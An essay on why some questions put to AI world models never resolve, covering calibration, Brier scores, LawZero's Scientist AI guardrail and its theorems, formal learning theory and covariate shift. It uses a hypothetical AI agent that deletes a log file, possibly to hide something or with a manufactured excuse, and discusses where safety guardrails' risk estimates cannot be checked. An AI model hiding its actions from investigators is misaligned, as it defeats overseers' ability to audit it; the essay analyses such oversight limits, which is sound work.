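# Degrees of unresolvability in questions put to AI world models

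## What it takes to check a probability

A world model is an AI system that represents how the world works and gives probabilities for statements about it. People can check such a system much as they check a weather forecaster, by comparing its probabilities with what happens. This check requires answers, but some answers come decades late, some cost more than anyone will pay, and some never come because the event depended on a step that nobody took. Questions therefore differ in how likely they are to ever get an answer that can be used to score a forecast, and a system with a good record on the questions that do may or may not be reliable on the rest.

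The difference matters because some researchers want to rest the safety of AI on such probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which explains observations and answers questions but has no goals. One intended use is as a guardrail. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI would compute the probability of various harms, and the action would go ahead only if the risk was tolerable. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026). Scientist AI has no public track record yet, so the case for trusting it rests on its design.

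### From a statement to a probability

The Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. A large language model also computes probabilities, but of which word comes next in a text. When a false claim is popular, such a model can predict the text very well without its probabilities indicating what is true.

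LawZero's remedy is to sort the training data before training the Predictor on it, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. Such a record is true even when the claim is false. The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the Predictor must infer from the evidence. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a hypothetical internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would repeat the claim. With attribution, the model would learn from each new text only about the people who write such things.

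The probability of an unobserved fact can be calculated from reports about it. Suppose the claim "this compound is toxic" starts at 50%, and a laboratory would report toxicity with probability 0.6 if the compound is toxic and 0.1 if it is not. One report of toxicity raises the probability to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A second report from an independent laboratory raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.01), or about 97%. If the second laboratory copied the first, the probability stays at 86%. The result depends on the 0.6, the 0.1 and the judgement that the laboratories are independent, any of which may be wrong. Arithmetic alone cannot reveal such an error, so someone has to test the compound.

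### Resolving and scoring a question

A question resolves when someone gets an answer they can use to score a forecast. Some questions have a true answer but can't be resolved. It either rained on the site of Montreal on 1 January 1030 or it did not, but no one kept a record. The same question about 1 January 2030 should resolve, provided that somebody decides beforehand which weather station to use and whether sleet counts as rain, and then reads the station's log on 2 January.

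Once a batch of questions has resolved, the simplest check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives many statements a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out true.

A forecaster is asked whether it will rain tomorrow in each of ten cities, and says 80% for five of them and 20% for the other five. It rains in four of the first five and one of the second five, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on this batch. The Brier score measures the quality of the same forecasts in a single number. It is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Here eight forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and each adds 0.04 to the total. The other two add 0.64 each. The total is 1.60, which divided by ten gives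 a Brier score of 0.16.

| Forecasts for the same ten cities | Cost of each of the 8 that leaned right | Cost of each of the 2 that leaned wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.196 |
| 50% for every city | 0.25 (no lean) | 0.25 (no lean) | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 50% everywhere is calibrated as well, since it rained in five cities out of ten, but the forecasts are useless for deciding where to take an umbrella. The Brier score penalises that, and it penalises the overconfidence of the 99% forecaster too. It also gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers. If an event has a true chance *t* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected cost is

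*t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*² = (*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*).

The last term measures the unpredictability of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The term (*p* − *t*)² is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one.

A system's answers can agree quite closely with one another and still be some way off the truth. This agreement is called coherence, and it is easy to confuse with calibration. A coherent system's direct answer to a question equals the average of its answers for each hidden case, weighted by the probability it gives each case. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured coherence and accuracy separately, on puzzles whose correct probabilities were known exactly. The most coherent of seven current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave direct answers that differed from its own weighted averages by 0.08 on average and from the correct probabilities by 0.34. Both figures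 are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

### Why one outcome settles so little

A single outcome can refute a probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%. If a world model gives a statement a 70% probability and the statement turns out false, the 70% may still have been right, because statements correctly given 70% should turn out false three times in ten.

Ten outcomes test a probability somewhat better than one. If ten independent statements each have a 70% chance of coming true, five or fewer will come true about 15% of the time, so five out of ten is at most weak evidence against the 70%. With a hundred such statements, the chance of fifty or fewer coming true is about 1 in 45,000, so that result would be a good reason to reject the 70%.

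This calculation depends heavily on the outcomes being independent. American presidential elections happen only once every four years, and forecast errors in the fifty states tend to go in the same direction. A forecast that covers every state therefore gets far fewer than fifty independent tests from each election. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, discuss how hard it is to evaluate the calibration of election forecasts and how that difficulty may affect the uncertainty forecasters choose to report.

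Small probabilities take even longer records to check, and a guardrail deals mostly with small probabilities. Suppose a system estimates a 0.1% risk of harm for each of many similar actions, but the true risk is 1%. After 100 actions, there is still a 37% chance that no harm has occurred. It takes about 300 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm. Even then, a single harm would not prove the estimate wrong, because 300 actions with a 0.1% risk would produce at least one harm about a quarter of the time.

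### The questions that matter most for safety

All of this requires knowing the outcomes. Among the questions that Fornasiere and colleagues would put to Scientist AI, "Will this spacecraft achieve orbit?" has an answer soon after launch, but "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" is harder to resolve. In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and it withholds the answer. The 30% estimate can't be scored because nobody will find out what would have happened if the system had released the figure.

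Questions about motives are also hard to check. An investigator who wants to know whether an AI agent deleted a log file to hide something can confirm that the file is gone and read any explanation the agent gave, but cannot observe the agent's intention. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, include statements about intentions, thoughts and beliefs among those that nobody can observe, and write that the best one can generally do is infer their probability.

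A world model will give a probability for such questions as readily as for questions about rain, and users can't tell from the probability alone whether it is based on a long record or none.

### What LawZero's paper argues and what it leaves open

The 2026 paper is LawZero's most careful statement of why people could trust the Predictor. Its argument starts from a mathematical target. Begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate explanation of the world, and favour simpler explanations. Then reweight the explanations by how well each accounts for a fixed collection of *n* records, written *D*ₙ. The result is the Bayesian posterior. For a statement *y* in a context *x*,

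*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ),

where *P*₀ is the prior. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor matches this posterior on every query. They call the posterior honest because the prior and the data fix its answers, and no preference about what happens next enters into them. An honest answer in this sense can still be mistaken.

The paper claims that, with enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it should seldom be confident where the posterior is not. For example, the share of queries where the Predictor answers above 95% but the posterior gives less than 90% should shrink towards zero. This follows from an assumption, which the paper does not prove, that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use. Because the guarantee only limits the share of failures among these queries,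 the Predictor can still be overconfident on a rare one.

The safety claim concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, a condition that LawZero calls consequence invariance. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. The other is the factor by which training can raise that fraction. If, for illustration, the fraction were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. They concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice. They argue that both are small because coordinated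 errors are rare. A harmful plan needs many false reassurances that fit together, and nothing in training favours them.

In this theorem, a Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm too far *according to the posterior*. If the posterior does not account for some hazard, a Predictor with the same gap can pass as safe. Bengio and colleagues write that their theorems do not establish whether the finite data contain enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. They also set aside harms from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, and the safety of AI agents built around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise presents it as a formal case that depends on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

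Bengio (2025) partly answered the worry about questions without outcomes in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it has worked out internally.) He acknowledged that most of the questions people want to ask, such as those about future harm, do not concern things known for certain to be true or false. He proposed replacing the uncertain statement with a definite one. For example, "harm will occur" becomes "the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95". Given the prior and the data, the new statement is either true or false, and enough computation could in principle decide which.

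This gives the Predictor a definite target even for questions about harm or intentions. But the computation only determines the posterior, and even a hazard that left no trace in the data has a posterior probability, possibly a very low one. Suppose the posterior assigns 1% to a harm that follows 20% of the time. A Predictor that reproduces the posterior exactly has zero training error. A record of outcomes would soon expose the mistake, because a hundred resolved questions of this kind would contain about twenty harms where the forecasts implied one. If the questions never resolve, the mistake stays in the system and none of the available numbers reveal it.

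## Why a question may never be scored, and how to grade the reasons

Whether anyone ever discovers a mistake like this depends on why the answers are missing. Time or money can remove some obstacles but not others. A large dam gives an example of each.

"Will the dam still be standing in 2090?" has an answer that anyone will be able to see, but not for decades. "Is there a crack deep inside the foundation?" has an answer today, but finding it would be expensive because engineers would have to drain the reservoir and drill. "If an earthquake of magnitude 7 strikes nearby before 2040, will the dam hold?" resolves only if such an earthquake strikes. If none does, the forecaster gets no score, however weak the dam was.

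Waiting won't settle the question "Would last spring's flood have overtopped the dam if the operators had kept the gates shut?" The operators opened the gates, so that alternative never happened and never will. Philosophers disagree about whether such a question has a true answer.

Sometimes an event destroys the means of scoring a question about it. For example, a large enough flood could carry away the only river gauge below a dam. Engineers could still estimate the peak afterwards from the mud on the trees, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to score the question.

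Finally, some facts can be inferred but never observed, such as the AI agent's reason for deleting the log file, or whether the inspector who certified the dam believed it was safe.

"Is it a good dam?" has a different problem, because someone with unlimited time, money and access could find the crack but would still have to ask what "good" means. Bengio and colleagues exclude such sentences from the statements their Predictor handles. They count "Red is the best color" as invalid and add context to get "Yoshua prefers the color red over others", which is true or false but is a different claim.

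When a question is only mildly vague, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty in its answer. An output of 40% for "it will rain tomorrow" could therefore mean a 40% chance of rain, or that sleet is certain and has a 40% chance of counting as rain. Tomorrow's weather will resolve the first kind of uncertainty, but the second will remain until somebody words the question more precisely.

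### The chance of resolution

Several obstacles can affect the same question, and most of them come in degrees. The chance of resolution puts them on one scale. It is the probability that a question *q* receives a usable answer by a date *t*, within a budget *b* and under a rule for acting *a*:

*R*(*q*; *t*, *b*, *a*).

All three conditions matter. For the crack in the foundation, *R* might be 1% by 2030 on the ordinary inspection budget, and 95% if the owner pays to drain the reservoir. For the earthquake question, *R* can't exceed the chance of an earthquake, whatever the budget.

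When a guardrail uses its risk estimates to decide which actions go ahead, each estimate also determines whether anyone can check it. Suppose the guardrail blocks every action with an estimated risk above 1%. If it estimates an action's risk at 0.9%, the action goes ahead and people can see whether harm follows. But at 1.1% it blocks the action, and the question of whether harm would follow has no chance of being resolved.

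The chance of resolution is a way to organise questions. It is itself a forecast, usually a rough one, and a low chance is not evidence that the world model's answer is wrong. It also doesn't show why a question is unlikely to be resolved. Two questions may both have a 1% chance of resolution, one because there is too little money and the other because it depends on a rare earthquake. A larger budget would help only with the first.

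### When only one answer can come in

A single number can also hide a difference between yes and no. Let *R*₁ be the chance of resolution if the true answer is yes, and *R*₀ the chance if it is no. If a share *p* of a large batch of questions has the true answer yes, then the share of yes among the resolved questions is

*p* *R*₁ / (*p* *R*₁ + (1 − *p*) *R*₀).

When *R*₁ and *R*₀ are equal, this is *p*, and the usual calibration check works. Suppose instead that the answer is yes for 30% of the questions, and that half of those questions are resolved, but only a tenth of the questions whose answer is no. Then 68% of the resolved questions will be yes, and a forecaster who correctly said 30% every time will look badly calibrated.

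In the extreme case, one of the two numbers is zero and resolution is one-sided. "Will X ever happen?" can resolve only as yes, because X could always still happen later. Suppose a forecaster says 30% for 100 such questions about different events, each with a true chance of 30%, and ten of the events have happened after ten years. Only those ten questions are scored, all as yes, so the forecaster's Brier score is 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Someone who had said 100% to everything would have a perfect score of 0. The Brier score normally gives forecasters a reason to be honest, but here it never penalizes them for predicting an event that doesn't happen.

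Adding a date solves this problem for many questions. "Will X happen by the end of 2035?" can be resolved yes or no on 1 January 2036, although an event in 2037 would count as a no. But "Will humanity survive to 2100?" has a date and can still only resolve yes, because nobody would be left to score a no.

### Kelly's hierarchy of hypotheses

Philosophers of science have studied the same asymmetry between yes and no. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, grades hypotheses by what observation can eventually settle. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, introduce his account with an observer who receives an endless sequence of observations, one at a time. A hypothesis is true or false of the whole sequence, but the observer has only ever seen a finite part of it.

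The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains the basic grades with ravens. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable, which means that if it is true, some finite number of observations will eventually prove it. If it is false, every raven observed will be black, and the question will stay open. "All ravens are black" is refutable, which means that if it is false, a counterexample will eventually turn up, but no number of black ravens can prove it true. "This AI agent will never cause serious harm" is also refutable, since a single case of serious harm would disprove it but no number of years without serious harm would prove it. A hypothesis that is both verifiable and refutable, such as "the first raven is black", is decidable.

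Some hypotheses are decidable only in the limit. Schulte and Juhl's example is "there are between one and three other intelligent life forms in the universe". They imagine an exhaustive space mission whose crew answers no until it finds a first life form, yes while it knows of one, two or three, and permanently no after it finds a fourth. The crew changes its answer at most twice and eventually settles on the right one, however many life forms exist. But unless it finds a fourth, it never knows that its current answer is final.

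"There are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle" is harder still. Schulte and Juhl show that every method of answering it fails on some possible course of discoveries. They imagine a demon that controls what physicists discover. The demon supplies new particles until the physicists conclude that there are infinitely many kinds, then stops until they conclude that the number is finite, then starts again. The physicists are wrong if they settle on "finite", because the demon then supplies new particles forever, and wrong if they settle on "infinite", because it then never supplies another. If they never settle, they have no answer.

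| Hypothesis | Grade | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first raven is black | Decidable | Resolves | Resolves |
| Some raven is not black | Verifiable | Resolves | Stays open |
| All ravens are black | Refutable | Stays open | Resolves |
| There are one to three other intelligent life forms | Decidable only in the limit | Stays open | Resolves if there are four or more, stays open if there are none |
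| There are finitely many kinds of particle | Not decidable even in the limit | Stays open | Stays open |

A theorem that Schulte and Juhl describe gives a reason for putting dates on questions. If only finitely many different observations are possible at each step, and a hypothesis is certain to resolve one way or the other, then there is a deadline, fixed in advance, by which it will have resolved. The possible sequences of observations form a tree, with each branch ending where the hypothesis resolves. Every branch ends, because the hypothesis is certain to resolve. A tree with finitely many branches at each fork and no endless branch is finite, so it has a longest branch, whose length is the deadline. So when only finitely many observations are possible at each step, a question without such a deadline might never resolve.

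Calibration, too, can be settled only in the limit. Schulte and Juhl discuss a coin whose long-run share of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. No finite run of tosses strictly rules out either value, but an observer who always guesses the value closer to the share so far will eventually reach the right one and stay with it. The same holds for a world model's 70% forecasts, if the only possibilities are that those forecasts come true 70% or 50% of the time in the long run.

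This hierarchy is little help to anyone who needs an answer soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a longstanding objection that a method can be sure to reach the truth eventually and still behave absurdly in the short run. One response is to add goals, such as changing one's mind as few times as possible, that restrict what a method can reasonably conclude today.

The hierarchy also assumes that the observer eventually gets the evidence. Genin (2018) states this assumption explicitly in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*: whatever information is true and available will eventually reach a diligent inquirer. This allows for delay, but it doesn't account for the expense of draining a reservoir or the possibility that the inquirer dies. "Will humanity survive to 2100?" is decidable for an observer who outlives humanity. Schulte and Juhl add that some behaviour appears only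 if a scientist intervenes, and that the intervention may change the system so much that other facts about it are lost.

### LawZero's grades

Bengio and colleagues grade statements by what the Predictor's data could ever contain or imply. Their definitions and remarks lead to four cases.

Some statements are directly observed, meaning they are in the dataset. Others are observable but never observed, such as the temperature at a particular place and minute that someone could have recorded but didn't. Formally, a statement is directly observable if data collection has a probability above zero of ever picking it up.

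Other statements follow from the data but take too much computation to work out. For example, a very large number determines its prime factors, but finding them could take more computing power than anyone has. Bengio and colleagues call a statement deducible from an event *E* if *E* has positive prior probability and the statement has a probability of exactly 0 or 1 given *E*. They count deducible statements as observable in principle, even if nobody ever completes the deduction.

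It isn't always clear whether a deduction is impossible or just takes a lot of computation. Genin gives the example of an unknown computer program. An observer can verify that it halts by waiting until it does, but can't verify by watching that it never will. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* compares this with David Hume's question of whether bread will always nourish us. Both "this program will never halt" and "bread will never cease to nourish" are refutable but not verifiable.

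The last case is the unobservable, such as an agent's intentions.

These grades are much coarser than the chance of resolution. A fact with a one-in-a-billion chance of being recorded counts as observable, just as tomorrow's weather does. The definition sets no limit on time or cost. It also doesn't grade yes and no separately, so "Humanity survives to 2100" is observable because someone may be there to record it, even though nobody could record the opposite. The grades don't yet cover questions about what would follow from releasing a particular answer, which a guardrail has to assess. Bengio and colleagues note that such interventions are technically outside their formal language and leave the extension to later work.

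The paper's guarantees depend on these grades. According to its result on accuracy for deducible statements, the Predictor can approach the ideal posterior in sorting them into true, false and unknown, given enough data and computation. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most statements are not deducible, and they ask a different question about those.

### Asking about the posterior instead

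The new question is the one Bengio proposed in his talk, about a statement's posterior probability. If *y* is the statement that the AI agent deleted the log file to hide something, and *x* is the context, the replacement for *y* is

"*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) < *b*", for some threshold *b*.

In LawZero's grades, this is a move from the unobservable statements to those that are deducible in principle, however expensive the deduction.

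A guardrail needs this kind of statement to check whether a risk is below a limit. It can use the Predictor's output as long as it leaves a margin for error. Suppose the output is known to be within 2 percentage points of the posterior, and the limit is 5%. If the output is 2%, the posterior is at most 4%, so the action can go ahead. If the output is 4%, the posterior could be as high as 6%, so the guardrail should not treat the action as safe. In the paper's version, the margin holds only with high probability.

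The definite answer still describes only the evidence. Say the prior probability that the agent was hiding something is 20%, and that an agent with something to hide would delete such a file with probability 0.8, against 0.2 for any other agent. Once investigators know about the deletion, the posterior is 50%, and the statement "the posterior is below 30%" is false. They then find a record showing that the disk was full, which is four times as likely if the agent had nothing to hide. The posterior drops to 20% and the statement becomes true, although the agent's reason for deleting the file has not changed. If the agent had filled the disk on purpose to create an excuse, a perfect Predictor would still answer 20% until investigators found a record that showed this.

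It is also hard to check whether the Predictor has the posterior right. Bengio and colleagues describe the posterior as intractable in general, and leave measuring the uncertainty from limited computing power to future work. Nobody can yet supply a figure like the example's 2 points for real questions about harm. Potash computed exact probabilities for small puzzles, but an investigator can't do so for an agent's motives given everything in a vast dataset.

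The paper notes that even in principle there is an exception, when the posterior exactly equals the threshold. Genin's treatment of measurement explains why. Imagine calculating the posterior ever more precisely, with a guaranteed range around each result. If the true value is 4%, the range will eventually lie entirely below the 5% threshold, which proves that the posterior is below it. If the true value is exactly 5%, every range, however narrow, includes numbers on both sides of 5%, so no finite calculation of this kind will refute the false claim that the posterior is below 5%.

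### One question, three obstacles

"If the company releases this AI agent, will the agent cause a catastrophe within thirty years that nobody survives?" is late, conditional and one-sided. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will release the agent now, and no chance that it will do so later. Until the thirty years are up, the question has no chance of resolving, whichever answer is right. After that, the chance is at most 10% if the answer is no, and still zero if the answer is yes. Waiting gets past the delay, and releasing the agent would meet the condition, at whatever risk that involves, but neither makes it possible to score a yes. Every question of this form that resolves will resolve as no, so a forecaster who always says 0% will have a perfect record.

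## When a record on scored questions covers unscored ones

People who rely on a world model have scores only for resolved questions and want to know how far to trust it on the rest. Similarly, a driving examiner watches a learner for forty minutes and then licenses them to drive for decades. That is reasonable for town traffic, which the test included, but less so for icy mountain roads.

Whether the scores carry over depends on how the two sets of questions differ. Describe each question by its features *x*, such as its subject and how far ahead it looks, and write *y* for its answer. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the mix of features differs between the two sets but the relation between features and answer stays the same:

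*P*(*y* | *x*, resolved) = *P*(*y* | *x*, unresolved).

*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) credits this assumption to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. If the assumption holds and the features include everything that affects forecast quality, a system should do as well on an unresolved question as on a resolved one with the same features.

The assumption fails when yes and no answers have different chances of being resolved. Even a question with a deadline has this problem before the deadline, when it can often resolve only as yes.

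### Reweighting the record

The support of a record is the set of features that occur with positive probability among its resolved questions. Overlap is the extent to which the unresolved questions fall within that support. Where they do, a calculation called importance weighting can correct for the different mix. Each resolved question gets a weight, the density ratio:

*w*(*x*) = share of unresolved questions with features *x* / share of resolved questions with features *x*.

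Suppose a world model has a record of 1,000 resolved questions, and its users have a list of unresolved ones that they care about.

| Group | Resolved questions | Share of the record | Share of the unresolved list | Weight of each resolved question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range politics | 800 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Short-range science | 190 | 19% | 20% | 1.05 |
| Five-year science | 10 | 1% | 40% | 40 |
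| Human extinction | 0 | 0% | 20% | Undefined |

Suppose the system's average Brier score is 0.10 on short-range politics, 0.15 on short-range science and 0.30 on five-year science. The unweighted average over the record is 0.11. The weighted average is 0.21, because the five-year questions, on which the system does badly, make up half of the total weight.

The weighted figure is also much less certain. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this loss, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 1,000 weights add up to 800 and their squares to about 16,260, so the result is

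800² / 16,260 ≈ 39.

If scores vary by similar amounts in every group, the weighted average is about as uncertain as a plain average over 39 questions. Each five-year question counts as much as 160 politics questions. Adding 9,000 politics questions would leave this effective sample size at 39, but adding 90 five-year questions would raise it to about 340.

Weighting can't help with the extinction questions, because they have no scores to weight. They make up a fifth of the list, and a Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so the average over the whole list is between 0.17 and 0.37. Allowing for chance in the other groups would widen that range. In learning theory, *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) similarly uses a separate term for cases outside the support, and its method assumes that this term is small. The term may not be small when a fifth of the list lies outside the support.

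### Weights without an upper limit

Resolved questions often become gradually rarer at longer horizons. Suppose half of them look one year ahead, a quarter two years, an eighth three years, and so on, while unresolved questions become only a fifth less common with each additional year. Every horizon is then within the support, but the weight rises without limit, from 0.4 at one year to 27 at ten years and about 3,000 at twenty. A record of 1,000 resolved questions would contain, on average, one that looks more than ten years ahead, and that question would have to represent 11% of the unresolved list. There is a 38% chance that the record would contain none.

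A longer record helps less than one might expect, because with weights like these the effective sample size becomes a smaller fraction of the record as the record grows.

Much of the theory avoids this case by assuming that the ratio has a fixed limit or that its exact values are known. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) makes neither assumption. Its method starts from a relative ratio, which in the usual form compares the unresolved list with a mixture of the list and the record. With an equal mixture, this ratio cannot exceed 2. For five-year science it is 0.40 / 0.205, or about 1.95. The method then cuts off the highest values, converts the rest back into ordinary weights and uses them to make predictions. The paper proves that the resulting error shrinks at the best possible rate or close to it. Estimating the weights requires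 the features of the unresolved questions but not their answers.

Capping the weights biases the estimate. In the earlier example, capping the relative ratio at 1.9 limits the largest ordinary weight to 19 and raises the effective sample size from 39 to 90. But the estimated Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.18 even though the system has not improved, because the five-year questions now count for less than their share of the list.

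For questions outside the support, no choice of weights works. Two worlds could have the same answers to all resolved questions, while the system's forecasts about extinction are excellent in one and worthless in the other. The system's record would be identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only the record must produce the same assessment in both.

### Practical and structural gaps

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate what a treatment does. They compare treated and untreated people of each kind, so they need some of both, a condition they call positivity. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, revisit a distinction two of them drew in 2010 between two ways this condition can fail. In the first, people of some kind can't receive the treatment, or almost never do. For example, doctors don't knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to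 it. In the second, people of the kind in question do sometimes receive the treatment, but by chance the study includes none who did.

The data can look the same either way. Zivich and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, in which all 15 people with one combination of features took the action under study. Perhaps nobody with that combination can avoid the action, or perhaps one in a hundred does and the sample missed them, which would happen 86% of the time with 15 people. They point out that we need background knowledge or an assumption to tell the two apart.

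The difference determines whether a larger study would help. *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) discusses both cases in a chapter based on a report written with Maya Petersen and others. A gap due to chance can close as the sample grows, though such gaps are common even in fairly large samples when there are many features. If the treatment is impossible for some people, a larger sample won't close the gap.

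With forecasts, resolution plays the role of treatment. Suppose a record includes 15 questions about cracks deep inside dam foundations, and none has resolved. If owners drain the reservoir and drill in one case out of a hundred, the gap is practical, because about 300 such questions would give a 95% chance of at least one answer. The gap is structural if owners never drain a reservoir, since no number of questions would then produce an answer.

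A gap is structural if the chance of resolution, *R*(*q*; *t*, *b*, *a*), stays at zero however many questions of the same kind people ask under the same conditions. Changing the conditions can turn a structural gap into a practical one. For example, a guardrail that blocks every action above its risk limit leaves a structural gap. If it let through a random sample of the actions above the limit whose possible harm was tolerable, as in the random audits discussed later, some questions about those actions would resolve.

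An *R* just above zero may be no more useful than an *R* of zero. Zivich and colleagues require the chance of treatment to exceed some small positive number, because doctors could give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, but perhaps too rarely to support an estimate. Likewise, if one question in a million resolves, the gap is practical in principle, but there may never be enough resolved questions to fill it.

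Epidemiologists can deal with a structural gap by narrowing the population, settling for a range, or relying on a model to fill in what is missing. In the example of the 1,000 questions, narrowing the population means making no claim about extinction, and settling for a range gives 0.17 to 0.37. Porter describes the general trade-off as moving somewhat away from the original question to get one that the data can answer. For a user who mainly wants to know about extinction, this may mean giving up the whole question.

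### Overlap depends on the description

So far the questions have come in four preset groups, but grouping them differently gives very different results for the same record.

| Description of the questions | Part of the list within the support | Effective sample size | Estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wording | None | 0 | None |
| Four groups | 80% | 39 | 0.21 for that part |
| Five-year science and extinction merged as "long-range" | All | 28 | 0.23 |
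| One group for everything | All | 1,000 | 0.11 |

Grouping questions by their full wording makes each one unique, so none overlap, while putting them all in a single group makes them all overlap but removes the correction. Merging extinction with five-year science makes the gap appear to close without adding any information about extinction. The estimate now assumes that the system forecasts extinction as well as it forecasts five-year science.

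A coarse description makes overlap easier to achieve but covariate shift harder to believe, because questions in the same group may differ in ways that matter. A fine description has the opposite problem. Twenty yes-or-no features give over a million combinations, so 1,000 resolved questions can cover at most one in a thousand of them.

The record can help in choosing some of the features. If scores on politics questions differ between countries by much more than chance would explain, country should be one of them. But the record can't show whether a feature matters if all the resolved questions share it. For example, every resolved question about a possible disaster had someone left alive to score it.

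It also matters whether the unresolved questions belong to a group with some resolved members or only resemble questions in another group. Ten of the five-year science questions have resolved, and applying their record to the rest assumes that those ten are typical, which people can test by waiting for more to resolve. Questions about the actions that a guardrail blocks can at best resemble questions about the actions it allows. If the limit is 1%, a blocked action with an estimated risk of 1.1% may closely resemble an allowed one at 0.9%, and it seems reasonable to apply the record to it. No allowed action has an estimated risk close to that of a blocked action at 60%. More outcomes for allowed actions would make the record at 0.9% more precise, but they wouldn't show how far above the limit the resemblance extends.

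Learning theory also needs to assume some resemblance between the cases a learner has seen and those it must predict. The computer scientists Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner, among others, have studied how many examples a learner needs when the two differ. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* reports that learning should be possible under covariate shift if the inverted density ratio, the share of the record divided by the share of the target, never gets arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, this ratio is 0.025 for five-year science and zero for extinction.

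Even a perfect ratio is not enough to make learning practical. If there are a million kinds of question and their answers follow no pattern, 1,000 resolved questions reveal the answers for at most 1,000 kinds, even when the record and the list have the same mix of kinds. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes minimum numbers of examples that learners need even when the right rule belongs to a known class.

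The survey also describes a positive result for a method that copies the answer of the most similar case seen so far. Under covariate shift and with a limit on the ratio, the method's expected error is at most twice the best achievable error, plus terms that depend on how the answers vary with the features and on the number of features. The guarantee is useful when similar questions tend to have similar answers. To apply it to a question about extinction, someone would have to argue that the most similar resolved question is similar in the ways that affect the answer.

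### LawZero's assumption of shared mechanisms

LawZero looks for the resemblance in the causes of events. In the framework of Bengio and colleagues, a causal model gives each variable a mechanism, a function that determines its value from its causes and some random noise. Roughly, the past variables are the statements in the dataset and everything that could have helped to cause them. The future variables are the rest, including the system's own released answers. Their Requirement 3.32 states that for every future variable *y* there is a past variable *y*′ with the same mechanism:

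*f*<sub>*y*</sub> = *f*<sub>*y*′</sub>.

They describe this as a formal version of the idea that causal laws don't change over time, and give the laws of physics as an example. Beliefs about which mechanism is right can still change as more data come in.

This would let a record cover questions that look nothing like those in it. Before 1969 there were no crewed Moon landings to count, but engineers could predict much of the first one because they had tested the engines and knew how gravity worked. Similarly, a Predictor that had learned the right mechanisms could combine them to answer a question about a new kind of event.

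One training design that Bengio and colleagues suggest depends on the requirement. The first part learns explanations from past data, and the second uses those explanations to predict the future. Errors in the second part can't change the explanations, so training can't select an explanation because of its consequences. This also means that the predictions can draw only on past mechanisms.

A gap can remain even when past and future cases share a mechanism, because the past data may not show what the mechanism is. Suppose a simplified mechanism determines whether a dam fails from two inputs, a strong earthquake and waterlogged ground. The data include dams that experienced neither, only the earthquake, or only the waterlogged ground, and all of them held. Under one possible mechanism, dams always hold. Under another, they fail when both conditions occur together. Both mechanisms fit the data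 perfectly, and either could apply to every dam, past and future. A prior that favours simple explanations would probably give more weight to the first. Dams that experienced both conditions are missing from the data, like the empty group in the example of Zivich and colleagues.

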